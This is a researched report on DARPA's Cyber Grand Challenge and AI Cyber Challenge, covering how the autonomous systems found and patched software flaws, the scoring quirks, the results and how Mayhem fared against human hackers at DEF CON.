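As soon as a binary arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, which are inputs paired with the original program's responses. It replayed them on each candidate patch to check whether the program still behaved the same way and how much slower it had become. This method is sensible when no specification exists, but the tests record a flawed program's behaviour rather than its author's intent, so they can't show whether some odd behaviour is a feature or part of the bug.

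By this point Mayhem had several versions of the same program: the original, a hardened one, and others with specific fixes. It compared their measured overhead and chose which to deploy. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless there was reason to think someone was attacking it. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem patched only ten services in the whole final.

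### Mechanical Phish patched nearly everything

Mechanical Phish shared much of this design. It found crashes with Driller, which combines fuzzing and symbolic execution. All seven finalists used the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop. About a dozen people built Mechanical Phish in roughly three person-years of work, most of it done in the three months before the final.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues use a small greeting program, with room for a 20-character name, to show how Mechanical Phish turns a crash into an exploit. The fuzzer supplies a longer name and the program crashes. Mechanical Phish replays the crash with every character treated as an unknown, and finds that the processor would have jumped to whatever address was given by characters 21 to 24. It then requires the first 20 characters to form a short piece of attack code and the next four to give that code's location in memory.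 A solver produces the exploit by finding a name that meets both conditions.

The system had such recipes for a few types of crash. A separate component looked for programs that leaked secret data without crashing, such as one that reads past the end of a buffer and prints the data there.

The recipes worked only if the program was already in a suitable state when it crashed. A human attacker often prepares that state first, for example by using another feature of the program to arrange its memory. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this. It found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 services but produced exploits for only 15. Its builders blamed part of the shortfall on their own errors, including a stray line of code that excluded every service with more than one program.

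Mechanical Phish relied only on general hardening for defence, because its builders ran short of people to finish the patches they had planned for specific flaws. The system scrambled return addresses in memory, so that an address overwritten by an overflow would become nonsense. It also stopped programs from sending out four consecutive bytes of the secret that rivals were trying to steal. DARPA had compiled most of the programs without the usual optimisation, so Mechanical Phish could make them more efficient, and the savings often offset all the overhead that the protection added.

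The organisers had set the 5% allowance partly to encourage narrow repairs of the actual flaw rather than general hardening, which was already well known. But many of the services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero, so DARPA padded every program with a PDF document and some code that processed it. During testing, the teams learned that they could strip out the padding to make room for hardening. Many replacements used fewer resources than the originals.

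The most instructive failure was inadequate testing of patches. Before the final, Shellphish tried its patches on the programs from the qualifier, and fewer than 2% broke a program or slowed it enough for the system to withdraw the patch. The team decided that thorough testing during the game was unnecessary. In the final, Mechanical Phish made patches for 78 of the 82 services and had to withdraw 17 of them (22%), ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it too much. The services were small programs for a simple operating system, and a machine that installs its own patches on a working network would need a much lower failure rate.

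### Xandra and the tricks of the game

The software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, competing as TECHx, built Xandra, which came second. According to the team's paper, *Xandra*, the system ranked first for security, second for availability and fourth for proving vulnerabilities in rivals' services. It therefore owed its place mainly to defence. Shellphish suspected that Xandra could detect attacks and patched only when it needed to, which would explain how it avoided unnecessary downtime.

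Some of the most inventive play had little to do with finding flaws. After stealing a secret, one team's exploits sent the victim's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time and might slow the victim's other services. Another team put fake vulnerabilities in its patched programs, and several rivals wasted attacks on them. When a third team's system had no working exploit, it guessed the secret data at random, and it guessed correctly once.

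Mechanical Phish's patches included code that froze a common analysis tool. DARPA used the same tool to show the game to the audience, and the display froze too. The machines' builders had written all of these tricks beforehand, so the tricks are not evidence that the machines could invent new attacks.

### Scores and flaws

The scores come from Team Shellphish, as do the counts of services that each system exploited and of services on which rivals exploited it.

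| Place | System | Team | Score | Services it exploited | Services rivals exploited on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
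| 7 | Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

The first-place and last-place scores differed by only 12.5%. Mechanical Phish exploited the most services and had the fewest of its own exploited by rivals.

Together, the seven systems proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 services. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, gave more detail. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, like the one in the greeting program. Eagle thought only one successful exploit properly attacked the heap, the area from which a program claims memory as it runs. Such attacks were harder because each service managed its heap with custom code that the systems had never seen.

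In at least five of the 20 services, the systems found flaws that the contest authors did not know about. This is the best evidence in the results that the machines were discovering flaws, not just recognising the kinds of mistake that such authors like to plant.

The machines also found crashes in some of the other 62 services, but a crash by itself didn't count in the final. Mechanical Phish alone had promising crashes in more than 25 services that it never exploited. The Debian scan had shown the same gap between crashing a program and breaking into it.

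No equivalent count exists for repairs. In the qualifier, the organisers tested every patch against exploits written by the services' authors. In the final they used only the competitors' exploits, because a patched service might differ so much from the original that the service authors' exploits would fail for reasons unrelated to whether the flaw was fixed. If no competitor had an exploit for a service, its patches went untested. Price and colleagues later thought that also using the service authors' exploits might have better demonstrated what the systems could repair.

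### How Mayhem won while idle

Around the middle of the final, a failure stopped Mayhem from producing new exploits, and it was out of action for most of the second half. It had made 185 of its 187 successful attacks in the first 49 rounds. It still won the $2 million first prize by 8,006 points, a margin of 3%.

Under the final's scoring formula, a service that its owner neither patched nor used for attack earned 2 points, half the theoretical maximum, in each round when nobody exploited it, and 1 point when somebody did. Three-quarters of the services were never exploited. A system that did nothing would have scored zero in the qualifier, but the organisers had changed the security term for the final.

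Shellphish estimated that a team that connected its system and then did nothing all day would have scored 255,678 points, which was 95% of Mayhem's score and more than five of the seven finalists scored. The estimate may be too low because it assumes that once any system had an exploit for a service, the idle team would suffer from it in every later round. It may also be too high, because rivals may have held back exploits against patched services that would have worked on the idle team's original versions. Shellphish thought this was unlikely to matter much because Mayhem had patched so little.

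The same method gives two hypothetical scores for Mechanical Phish. It would have scored 267,065 points and come second if it had never patched. If it had patched each service only after launching its own exploit against that service, it would have scored 271,506 and beaten Mayhem by 1,464 points.

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3 |
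| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3 |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2 |
| Patch after attacking | 271,506 | 1 |

The contest's most effective attacker would have scored 11,387 points more by attacking without patching than by doing nothing, so its 402 successful attacks earned it roughly that much. It lost more, about 17,000 points, to the downtime its patches caused.

Shellphish had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, based on how many programs had crashed in the qualifier and on its own results in practice. At that rate, patching everything would have made sense, but the actual figure was 24%. Mayhem patched rarely, which suited a contest with few working exploits, and its breakdown halfway through made it patch even less. Rivals exploited its services more often than Mechanical Phish's, but each such round usually lost it about half as many points as a round offline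 would have.

Mayhem might have won easily if it had kept running, as Shellphish acknowledged. In the 49 rounds before it failed, it exploited ten services, while Mechanical Phish exploited six. The ranking is still a poor guide to how well the systems could find and repair flaws, because it depended heavily on a guess about how often attacks would succeed.

Measurement errors could also have changed several places from second to sixth, though not Mayhem's win. In a service's first round, no system could yet have changed anything, so all seven should have had the same availability score. Their averages instead ranged from 0.9985 down to 0.9824, with Shellphish the lowest.

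There was also a dispute over what Shellphish called cross-talk. After Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services collapsed, and it withdrew every patch. Shellphish listed this among the difficulties with DARPA's scoring. Price and colleagues described a similar case, without naming the team, as self-inflicted because one service was using so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same computer. If that is what happened to Mechanical Phish, the organisers have the better case, since services on a real server share a processor too. But a human administrator would probably have looked for the one faulty patch before removing all of them.

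### Old flaws in new programs

DARPA included some famous past flaws, rebuilt in small programs for DECREE. One was the buffer overflow in Microsoft's database server that let the SQL Slammer worm spread around the world within minutes in January 2003. Brumley used the Slammer challenge to explain how Mayhem tested its patches.

Another was Crackaddr, a flaw in Sendmail, a program that handled much of the internet's email. It became public in 2003. When Sendmail tidied up an address, it kept track of the brackets to work out how much room was left in a buffer. A missing step in the count made it overestimate the room a little more with every pair of brackets, until the text ran past the buffer's end. Flaws like this are difficult for symbolic execution because nothing goes wrong on any single pass through the code, and the number of possible paths grows with each bracket.

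These replays are a useful test of whether a machine can handle the logic of a historically important mistake. They don't show that it could have found the mistake in the original product, which was many times larger and ran on an ordinary operating system. Slammer spread because so many owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

### Beyond DECREE

The final showed that full autonomy was possible. For nine hours, machines found flaws in unfamiliar programs, wrote exploits and patches, and decided when to use them, without human involvement.

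Keeping the systems running was itself an achievement. DARPA gave each team 64 servers but let teams use the equipment that would run the game for only about half an hour at a time, usually without notice. One of these sessions began while Shellphish's database was offline, so the team started the components by hand and tracked their results on paper. In Shellphish's own tests, its system, Mechanical Phish, kept working when two-thirds of its servers failed. The short sessions on DARPA's equipment could not expose every fault that might appear over a whole day, as Mayhem's breakdown illustrates.

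The contest provides little evidence about how the same systems would have done on ordinary software. The services were small and self-contained. Most had been compiled in the way that makes a binary easiest to disassemble, and few included code meant to conceal how they worked. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues listed these features as reasons their patching method had succeeded, and did not expect satisfactory results on large programs.

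Outsiders could not fully check the scoring either. In April 2017, Stortz complained that DARPA had still not released the scoring code or the version of the operating system kernel used in the final, which ruled out much of the analysis researchers wanted to do.

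## The AI Cyber Challenge: the same test on real software

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was DARPA's second contest for autonomous systems that find and patch software flaws. It ran from 2023 to 2025, replaced the CGC's miniature programs with real open-source software, and let the systems use language models. DARPA organised it with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, which wanted to better protect the software that hospitals depend on.

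Forty-two teams entered, and seven got through the semifinal in August 2024, receiving $2 million each to prepare for the final. The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, during which no human could intervene. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third.

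Some competitors had also taken part in the 2016 challenge. Shellphish reached the final again, Theori's team included former members of the Mayhem team, and Lacrosse entered an updated version of a system it had built almost ten years earlier, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They studied the code of all seven systems and the organisers' database. Their group includes members of three finalist teams, among them the winner, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest for DARPA.

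### Real projects, planted flaws

The organisers took 24 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing important open-source software. Fourteen were in C and ten in Java. They included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which displays network traffic. The smallest had 16,000 lines of code and Wireshark had 4.9 million.

The 48 scored challenges contained 63 known flaws. Nearly all were *synthetic vulnerabilities*, flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The organisers modelled them on past flaws but wrote most of them from scratch, because the original flaws and their fixes might have been in a language model's training data.

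In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project, and in the other 32 it had six hours to find flaws that a recent change had introduced. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, so a system could score in them only by finding a real one.

OSS-Fuzz also supplied harnesses and sanitizers. A *harness* is a small program that passes a fuzzer's input to one part of a project, such as the code that opens images. A *sanitizer* is a set of checks, added to a program when it is compiled or run, that stop it as soon as it does something forbidden, such as writing past the end of a buffer. The systems worked autonomously, but people had prepared the software for them by writing the harnesses in advance. The five challenges without harnesses did not count towards the score.

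| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 small services on DECREE | 48 challenges from 24 open-source projects |
| Material given to the systems | Binaries | C and Java source code, with harnesses |
| Proof of vulnerability | Control of the program, or a stolen secret | A crash, or a failure that a sanitizer reports |
| Contact between rivals | Direct attacks | Rivals' proofs tested each patch |
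| Other tests of a patch | Functional tests, performance | Organisers' proofs, functional tests, manual review |
| Length | About nine hours | About 143 hours |

The 2025 contest used much harder software than the 2016 one but required an easier proof of each vulnerability. DARPA had dropped the attacking half of the contest, so AIxCC provides evidence about the forecasts of automatic repair but very little about autonomous attack.

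In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), the maintainer of curl described the flaws the organisers had planted in that project. One made curl copy part of a website's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, the same mistake as in the greeting program. Others were crude errors in made-up protocols, one named "totallyfineprotocl". He found the flaws "rather straight forward" and thought future contests should be harder, though he had seen only part of the code and had hardly looked at other projects.

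A mistake that is obvious in the source code can still be hard to reach with an input. Zhang and colleagues report that all seven systems failed on two of the curl flaws because an input had to pass through encryption or similar scrambling before reaching the faulty code.

### Two points for a proof, six for a patch

The AIxCC (2025) scoring guide rewarded repair more than discovery, with up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for a proof of vulnerability. The organisers also sent out 13 warnings of possible flaws, five of them false, and a system earned up to 1 point for each warning it judged correctly. A system could also submit a *bundle* stating which proof, patch and warning concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and an incorrect one could lose up to 7.

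The value of a proof, patch or judgement fell steadily from 100% at the start of a challenge to 50% at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the points for each challenge by a factor for accuracy:

**multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴**

Here *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were correct.

Suppose the greeting program is part of a 12-hour challenge. A system proves the overflow after three hours, when a proof is worth 87.5% of 2 points, or 1.75. It submits a patch after six hours, when a patch is worth 75% of 6 points, or 4.5. It earns half their combined value, another 3.125, for bundling the two correctly, which brings the total to 9.375 points.

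If the system also submitted three worthless patches, half its six submissions would be correct, the multiplier would be 0.94, and it would keep 8.8 points. If it submitted nine worthless patches instead, it would keep 6.4. The penalty is small for a few bad patches and much larger for many, which is similar to how a busy maintainer might react.

A patch had to stop every proof of the flaw produced by any team or the organisers. This fixed a weakness of the 2016 final, where a patch went untested if no rival had a working exploit. An idle system now earned nothing, whereas in 2016 it would have come close to winning.

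### From code to patch in Atlantis

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe the winning system, which Team Atlanta built as several nearly independent systems under a common manager.

When a challenge arrives, the manager compiles the project in several versions, some of which record which parts of the code each input reaches. It then allocates a quarter of the challenge's language-model budget to patching and most of the rest to searching. The team planned on about 1,500 processor cores for a 12-hour challenge and 3,000 for a six-hour one.

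For a project in C, two systems search for flaws at once. Atlantis-C runs three different fuzzers in parallel and passes useful inputs between them, while a language model writes starting inputs and suggests ways to vary them. Atlantis-Multilang relies more on language models, which read the harness to work out what kind of input it takes, write small programs that generate such inputs, and look for suspicious code and try to trigger it.

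When an input crashes the program, the manager runs that input again to confirm the result. If the challenge concerns a recent change, it also tries the input on the older version of the project, because a flaw that was already there doesn't count. It compares the chain of functions that led to the crash with those from earlier crashes to remove duplicates. If the crash appears new, the manager submits the proof at once and requests a patch.

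Atlantis had eight patching agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to work through a task. Six were the team's own and two were existing coding assistants. An agent started with the crash report, which for the greeting program would point to the line that copies the name. It searched the project for related code and wrote a change. Atlantis then rebuilt the project, reran the proof and ran the project's own tests. If any step failed, the agent got the result and tried again. Atlantis stopped when one agent produced a patch that passed.

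Before submitting a patch, the manager checks whether the patch also stops other crashes, because one flaw can cause several and a second patch for the same flaw would lower the team's accuracy. It then bundles the patch with its proof.

Atlantis could also write a patch for a flaw it had not proved. Team Atlanta debated allowing this and decided against it to protect the system's accuracy.

The system used separate searchers so that it had a backup if one failed. Atlantis-C needed specially compiled versions of a project, which might fail to build, while Atlantis-Multilang used more ordinary ones. In the system's logs, which are incomplete, Multilang accounts for about 71% of the productive results.

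Hours before the deadline, the team discovered in a test that one line of code could have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. The team had told Atlantis not to patch harnesses, which it recognised by the letters "fuzz" in the file's location. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" into the names of the test projects, so Atlantis would have refused to patch any file in them. The team fixed the rule in time, and later found that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

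### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Trail of Bits built Buttercup on conventional fuzzing and used language models only where older tools did poorly. The models wrote Python programs that generated inputs for the fuzzers. The team split repair among four agents, which analysed the cause, chose a strategy, wrote the patch and reviewed failures. The team thought well-divided tasks did not need the most expensive models. Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to Trail of Bits (2025), and spent $39,600, compared with $103,300 for Atlantis.

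Theori (2025) took the opposite approach with RoboDuck, using language models for every part of the job and keeping fuzzing as a backup, partly because such a system would improve whenever the models did.

RoboDuck first collects possible bugs from Infer, a tool that examines code without running it, and from language models that read the code in pieces. Most are false alarms. Theori put Infer's false alarm rate in this role at around 99.9%.

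RoboDuck filters these suspicions in two steps. First, a language model labels each one "likely" or "unlikely", and the system ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each word. This costs about a tenth of a cent per suspicion. An agent then investigates at most the top fifth, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 suspicions, the first step would cost $10 and the second up to $1,000, compared with $5,000 for having the agent investigate them all.

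Another agent tries to trigger each suspected flaw that remains. It uses an *input encoder*, a Python function that turns values such as a user name and password into the exact bytes that a harness expects. RoboDuck tests the encoder separately, using a debugger to check, for example, that the user name ends up in the right variable. The agent can then concentrate on choosing which values to send.

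RoboDuck starts writing a patch while it is still trying to prove the flaw exists. Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches for flaws it had not proved, which no method that depends on crashes could have produced. But only 44% of RoboDuck's submissions were correct. Theori lost 16.3 points to the resulting penalty and missed second place by 8.7. Most of the errors came in bursts on a few challenges, so the 44% figure understates RoboDuck's usual accuracy.

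### What language models added to fuzzing

To measure how much newer methods contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same challenges, without language models. The fuzzers proved 34 of the 63 planted flaws. A technique that all seven finalists had used in 2016 could therefore prove more than half the flaws, given source code, ready-made harnesses and enough computers.

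The organisers had intended some of the flaws to be easy. In one project, shadowsocks, they wanted to test whether systems could patch five similar overflows and tell them apart.

The contestants found 22 flaws that the ordinary fuzzers missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these discoveries to help from language models.

Language models could produce inputs in complicated formats. A fuzzer that changes random bytes in a PDF usually produces a broken file, which the program rejects before reaching any interesting code. Triggering one flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDFs, required a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form. A language model can infer the format from the code and write a script that builds the file.

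The models could also analyze recent code changes. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the system received the change that introduced the flaw. A model could read the new lines, work out what would make them fail, and trace how an input might reach them. In a few cases the path went through function pointers, where the function to be called is determined only when the program runs.

The third advantage was in passing logical checks. Some flaws could be reached only by getting past a text pattern, a compression step or an arithmetic condition. Driller failed on checksums in 2016, but a script written by a language model can calculate the correct checksum each time.

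The models had to write such scripts to do this reliably. They made errors when they tried to work through encryption themselves, as the two unsolved curl flaws required.

The evidence for all this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the proper test would be to rerun a system without its language models, which nobody did. Their best substitute is the result from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, whose system used only ordinary parallel fuzzing and language models but still proved several flaws that fuzzing alone did not. Longer fuzzing or better starting inputs might also have raised the figure of 34.

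Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, told The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go". The 2025 results support him, since the winner used the widest range of older techniques and also spent the most on language models.

The Java challenges bear on the 2015 objection that machines would miss logic errors. Some of the Java flaws were logic errors, such as one that lets a visitor reach files outside the permitted folder. Systems found several of them, but with help from sanitizers, which stop a program when it is about to do something like this. Triggering a mistake that no sanitizer checks for, such as a missing password test in an unusual place, would not have counted as proof of a flaw.

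### 54 flaws found, 43 patched

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the table, the counts of proved flaws come from Kim and colleagues, and the scores and spending come from Zhang and colleagues. The number of correct patches is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' submission counts and accuracy rates.

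| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

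The best system found 43 of the 54 on its own, and the others each found between one and 41.

Two sets of percentages are in use. On stage, the programme manager Andrew Carney said that 77% of the flaws had been found and 61% patched. His slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show that he divided by 70 flaws. DARPA later recounted the flaws and settled on a total of 63, which raised the percentages to 86% and 68%, although the numbers found and patched did not change.

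DARPA's corrected article also gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems patched, but 68% is the share of all 63 flaws. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they identified.

In the 2024 semifinal, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). Performance had clearly improved by the final, but the two rounds were different tests. The semifinal used five projects and a restrictive environment, and teams earned credit for a patch only if they had their own proof of the flaw. The language models also improved between rounds, and the published results don't show how much each change contributed.

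The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. Mike Walker had wanted to cut repair time to "minutes or seconds", so AIxCC reached the slower end of his goal. But a system's work ended when it submitted a patch to the organisers. Nobody had to approve the patch, release it or install it on a working network.

The systems also relied on models of that period, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have surpassed them, and Zhang and colleagues already described a jump in ability in early 2026.

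### The $152 figure

DARPA said the average cost "per competition task" was about $152. It compared this with the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The ACTION AI Institute, which supported Shellphish's research, interpreted the $152 as the average cost of identifying and patching a vulnerability.

It is much less than that. Carney's slide defines it as the cost of one successful task, and a task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning, or a bundle. A system that proved a flaw, patched it and bundled the two had therefore completed three successful tasks.

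Even this definition is generous. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, the total implies about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right or wrong, that counted towards the teams' accuracy. The $152 figure must include many successes that earned no separate credit, probably repeated proofs of the same flaw. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

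Total spending was about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws found, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched. These figures are too high as estimates for running one system, because they include the cost of seven systems finding many of the same flaws. Atlantis spent about $2,400 for each flaw it proved and RoboDuck about $940.

These amounts exclude the teams' two years of work and the labour of preparing the harnesses. The running costs were still modest by the standards of professional security work, even with the most favourable figure corrected.

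### Real flaws that nobody had planted

Because the projects were real, the systems could also find zero-days. DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and every team had found at least one. The systems produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. The maintainers of one project had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days in ten projects, with patches for 12. They don't explain the increase, but the most likely reason is that the first count was provisional. Carney's slide marked it as awaiting the completion of disclosure (telling maintainers privately about each flaw), which began only after the final. A count made on the day of the prize-giving was bound to change, because someone has to reproduce each crash, decide whether it is a separate flaw and check that it is new.

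These 25 flaws are fewer than the planted ones but better evidence, because no contest author had designed them to be findable and Google had been fuzzing most of the projects for some time without catching them. The EFF staff's reason for calling the CGC systems harmless no longer applied, although AIxCC teams proved a flaw by causing a crash, and turning a crash into a break-in would have taken further work.

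### Reliability decided the ranking

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the differences in score to how well the systems kept running.

Buttercup and RoboDuck competed well at first, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases. The main suspected cause is a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not clean up its files. Lacrosse's central scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Many easy flaws appeared in the later phases, so a system that broke down early missed points an ordinary fuzzer could have earned.

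Smaller faults also hurt teams' results. 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner, but finished sixth because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly and spent $2,900 of the $50,000. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge from one Java project, POI, without reporting an error.

The exact causes are uncertain because the teams sent the organisers only part of their logs. The overall pattern is easier to trust because it can be seen in the times at which each team scored. This pattern also makes the ranking a poor guide to which method of finding flaws was best, as it was in 2016.

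Mike Walker's vision of self-repairing software requires a system that works unattended for months. In 2025, three of the seven best systems in the field had severe failures within six days.

### Patches that pass every test

A *semantically incorrect patch* passes the automatic tests but leaves the flaw in place or changes the program's intended behavior. For example, cutting every name off at eight characters would remove the overflow in the greeting program and pass a test that greets Anna, but the program would then greet Christopher as "Christop".

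People reviewed the contest patches after the final to catch such errors. Atlantis and Buttercup were among the more accurate systems, but of their patches that counted, six of Atlantis's 37 (16%) and five of Buttercup's 24 (21%) were semantically incorrect. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct. That is perhaps because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but Zhang and colleagues think it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

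They also tested two standalone patching agents on the contest flaws, one from Atlantis and the other Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 46% of the Atlantis agent's and 38% of Claude Code's were wrong. The full systems did better largely because they checked more, for instance by testing a patch against several proofs of the same flaw.

The errors were of a sort that a tired programmer might make:

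- To stop a program from looping forever, an agent set a maximum number of repetitions and left the cause of the loop alone.
- A patch to an image library prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures.
- A patch removed an instruction that released memory, so the program no longer crashed but slowly used up more memory than it needed.
- In Wireshark, agents trusted the length that a network packet claimed to have, when the correct fix was to use the length that the program had verified.

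Mechanical Phish withdrew a similar share of its patches in 2016, 22%. But those patches broke programs or slowed them down, and the system could measure this and restore the originals. The bad patches of 2025 caused no such measurable problems. If a company had let Atlantis install its own patches, roughly one in six would have been wrong but still passed the company's tests.

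## Machines against human hackers, 2016 to 2026

In both of DARPA's contests, machines competed only with other machines, so neither tested Mike Walker's forecast that a machine would win the top human contest. The first test began the day after the CGC final, when Mayhem played 14 human teams in the DEF CON capture-the-flag final.

### Mayhem at DEF CON 24

Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), the group that ran the DEF CON contest, redesigned it so that a machine could play. In earlier years, each team had maintained its own server and launched its own attacks. The 2016 contest followed the CGC's format, in which programs were written for DECREE and a central scoring system launched every exploit.

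In LegitBS's example of the rules, a team uploads an exploit in round 16. Each round from round 17, the team gains points from the exploit and the victim loses points, until the victim uploads a patch in round 20. As in the CGC, the patched program is then offline for a round, and rivals can download it and run it as their own.

These are some of the results from LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016):

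| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 |
| 14 | Samurai (written 侍) | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem finished 1.8% behind Samurai, with 63% of the score of the winner, PPP. That percentage probably overstates how well Mayhem played relative to PPP, because much of every team's total likely came from programs that nobody attacked. LegitBS said the contest used the CGC's format. If it also used the CGC's scoring formula, a program earned 2 points in a round when nobody exploited it and 1 point when somebody did. A team with ten untouched programs would collect 2,000 points in 100 rounds without doing any work. In that example, 1.8% is 36 points, which a team would lose if one of its programs were exploited for 36 rounds, so patching a single program sooner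 could have decided who came last.

A mistake by the organisers makes the small gap even harder to interpret. LegitBS had told some teams that the system would rerun their exploits in every later round, but during the contest it didn't. A team that relied on this could have scored in only one round with an exploit that should have scored in dozens. LegitBS replayed the game afterwards to correct the scores. The replay could not show how the victims would have responded to seeing the attacks every round, though some would surely have patched sooner.

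LegitBS said Mayhem was ahead of human teams "many times" during the game, and Brumley wrote that it was beating some of them on two of the three days. Alexandre Rebert, who captained the Mayhem team, said it was second or third from last for the main part of the competition, so it was beating one or two of the 14 human teams.

### Traffic records with the addresses swapped

Rebert was speaking to Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a ForAllSecure podcast episode. Vamosi also interviewed members of PPP, the Carnegie Mellon University team that Brumley mentored. Two of them, identified in the podcast as Tyler and Ned, had also worked on Mayhem.

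They blamed part of the result on untested infrastructure. DARPA's organisers had worried that details of their own infrastructure would leak, so LegitBS had to write its own version with the same interface. Tyler said LegitBS never really had a chance to test that version with Mayhem.

Both contests gave each team a record of the network traffic reaching its programs, which players often use to find a rival's exploit and build their own from it. But LegitBS's version swapped the sender and receiver, so when PPP attacked Mayhem, the record showed Mayhem attacking PPP. The human players noticed and read the entries backwards. The swap seriously hurt Mayhem, which had no procedure for errors in the rules of the game. It could not use the traffic data until Rebert spent much of a night correcting for the swap, after which it found a few more crashes.

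Rebert could do this because the organisers had relaxed the rules to let a few people work on Mayhem during the contest. Mayhem, which finished last, was therefore mostly autonomous with some emergency human help, so even a win would not have strictly fulfilled Walker's forecast.

Ned said he still did not know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms. The excuse is reasonable, but the human teams received the same faulty records and coped with them in minutes. Rebert concluded that machines are "not very flexible".

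### A dozen hard programs

Tyler gave another reason for the result. The CGC had used about 100 programs, most of them easy or of medium difficulty, whereas the DEF CON final had at most a dozen, all very hard.

The number of programs mattered as much as their difficulty. The CGC ran 82 services in nine hours, less than seven minutes for each, so no human team could have studied them all. With a dozen programs over three days, several people could spend hours on each. Mayhem's ability to search many programs at once helped little when there were so few, and its extra computers could only repeat the same kinds of search on the same programs.

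Brumley added abstraction to the human side of his contrast, alongside intuition and creativity, and scalability to the machine side, alongside precision and brute force. Abstraction means leaving out details. A person can think of the greeting program as "something that copies a name" and ignore the individual instructions, while Mayhem had to track every one.

His example of creativity was the timing attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to answer. If a program checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, a slower refusal means more letters were right. A person had to invent the attack, but once a machine is programmed to look for such leaks, it can check all the software in the world for them.

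Mayhem's best moment in the contest was exploiting a bug that required precision. George Hotz, who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, was playing for PPP when he found the bug, which let an attacker write a single zero just outside the memory a program had set aside. He thought it would be "really annoying to exploit". While he was still working on it, Mayhem attacked PPP with a working exploit.

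As Tyler described it, the zero replaced the last part of a stored address, so the program fetched its saved variables from the wrong place. The attacker could then exploit the program again in another way and take control. The exploit needed exact knowledge of the program's state at every stage, and Brumley wrote that Mayhem worked it out in a fraction of a second.

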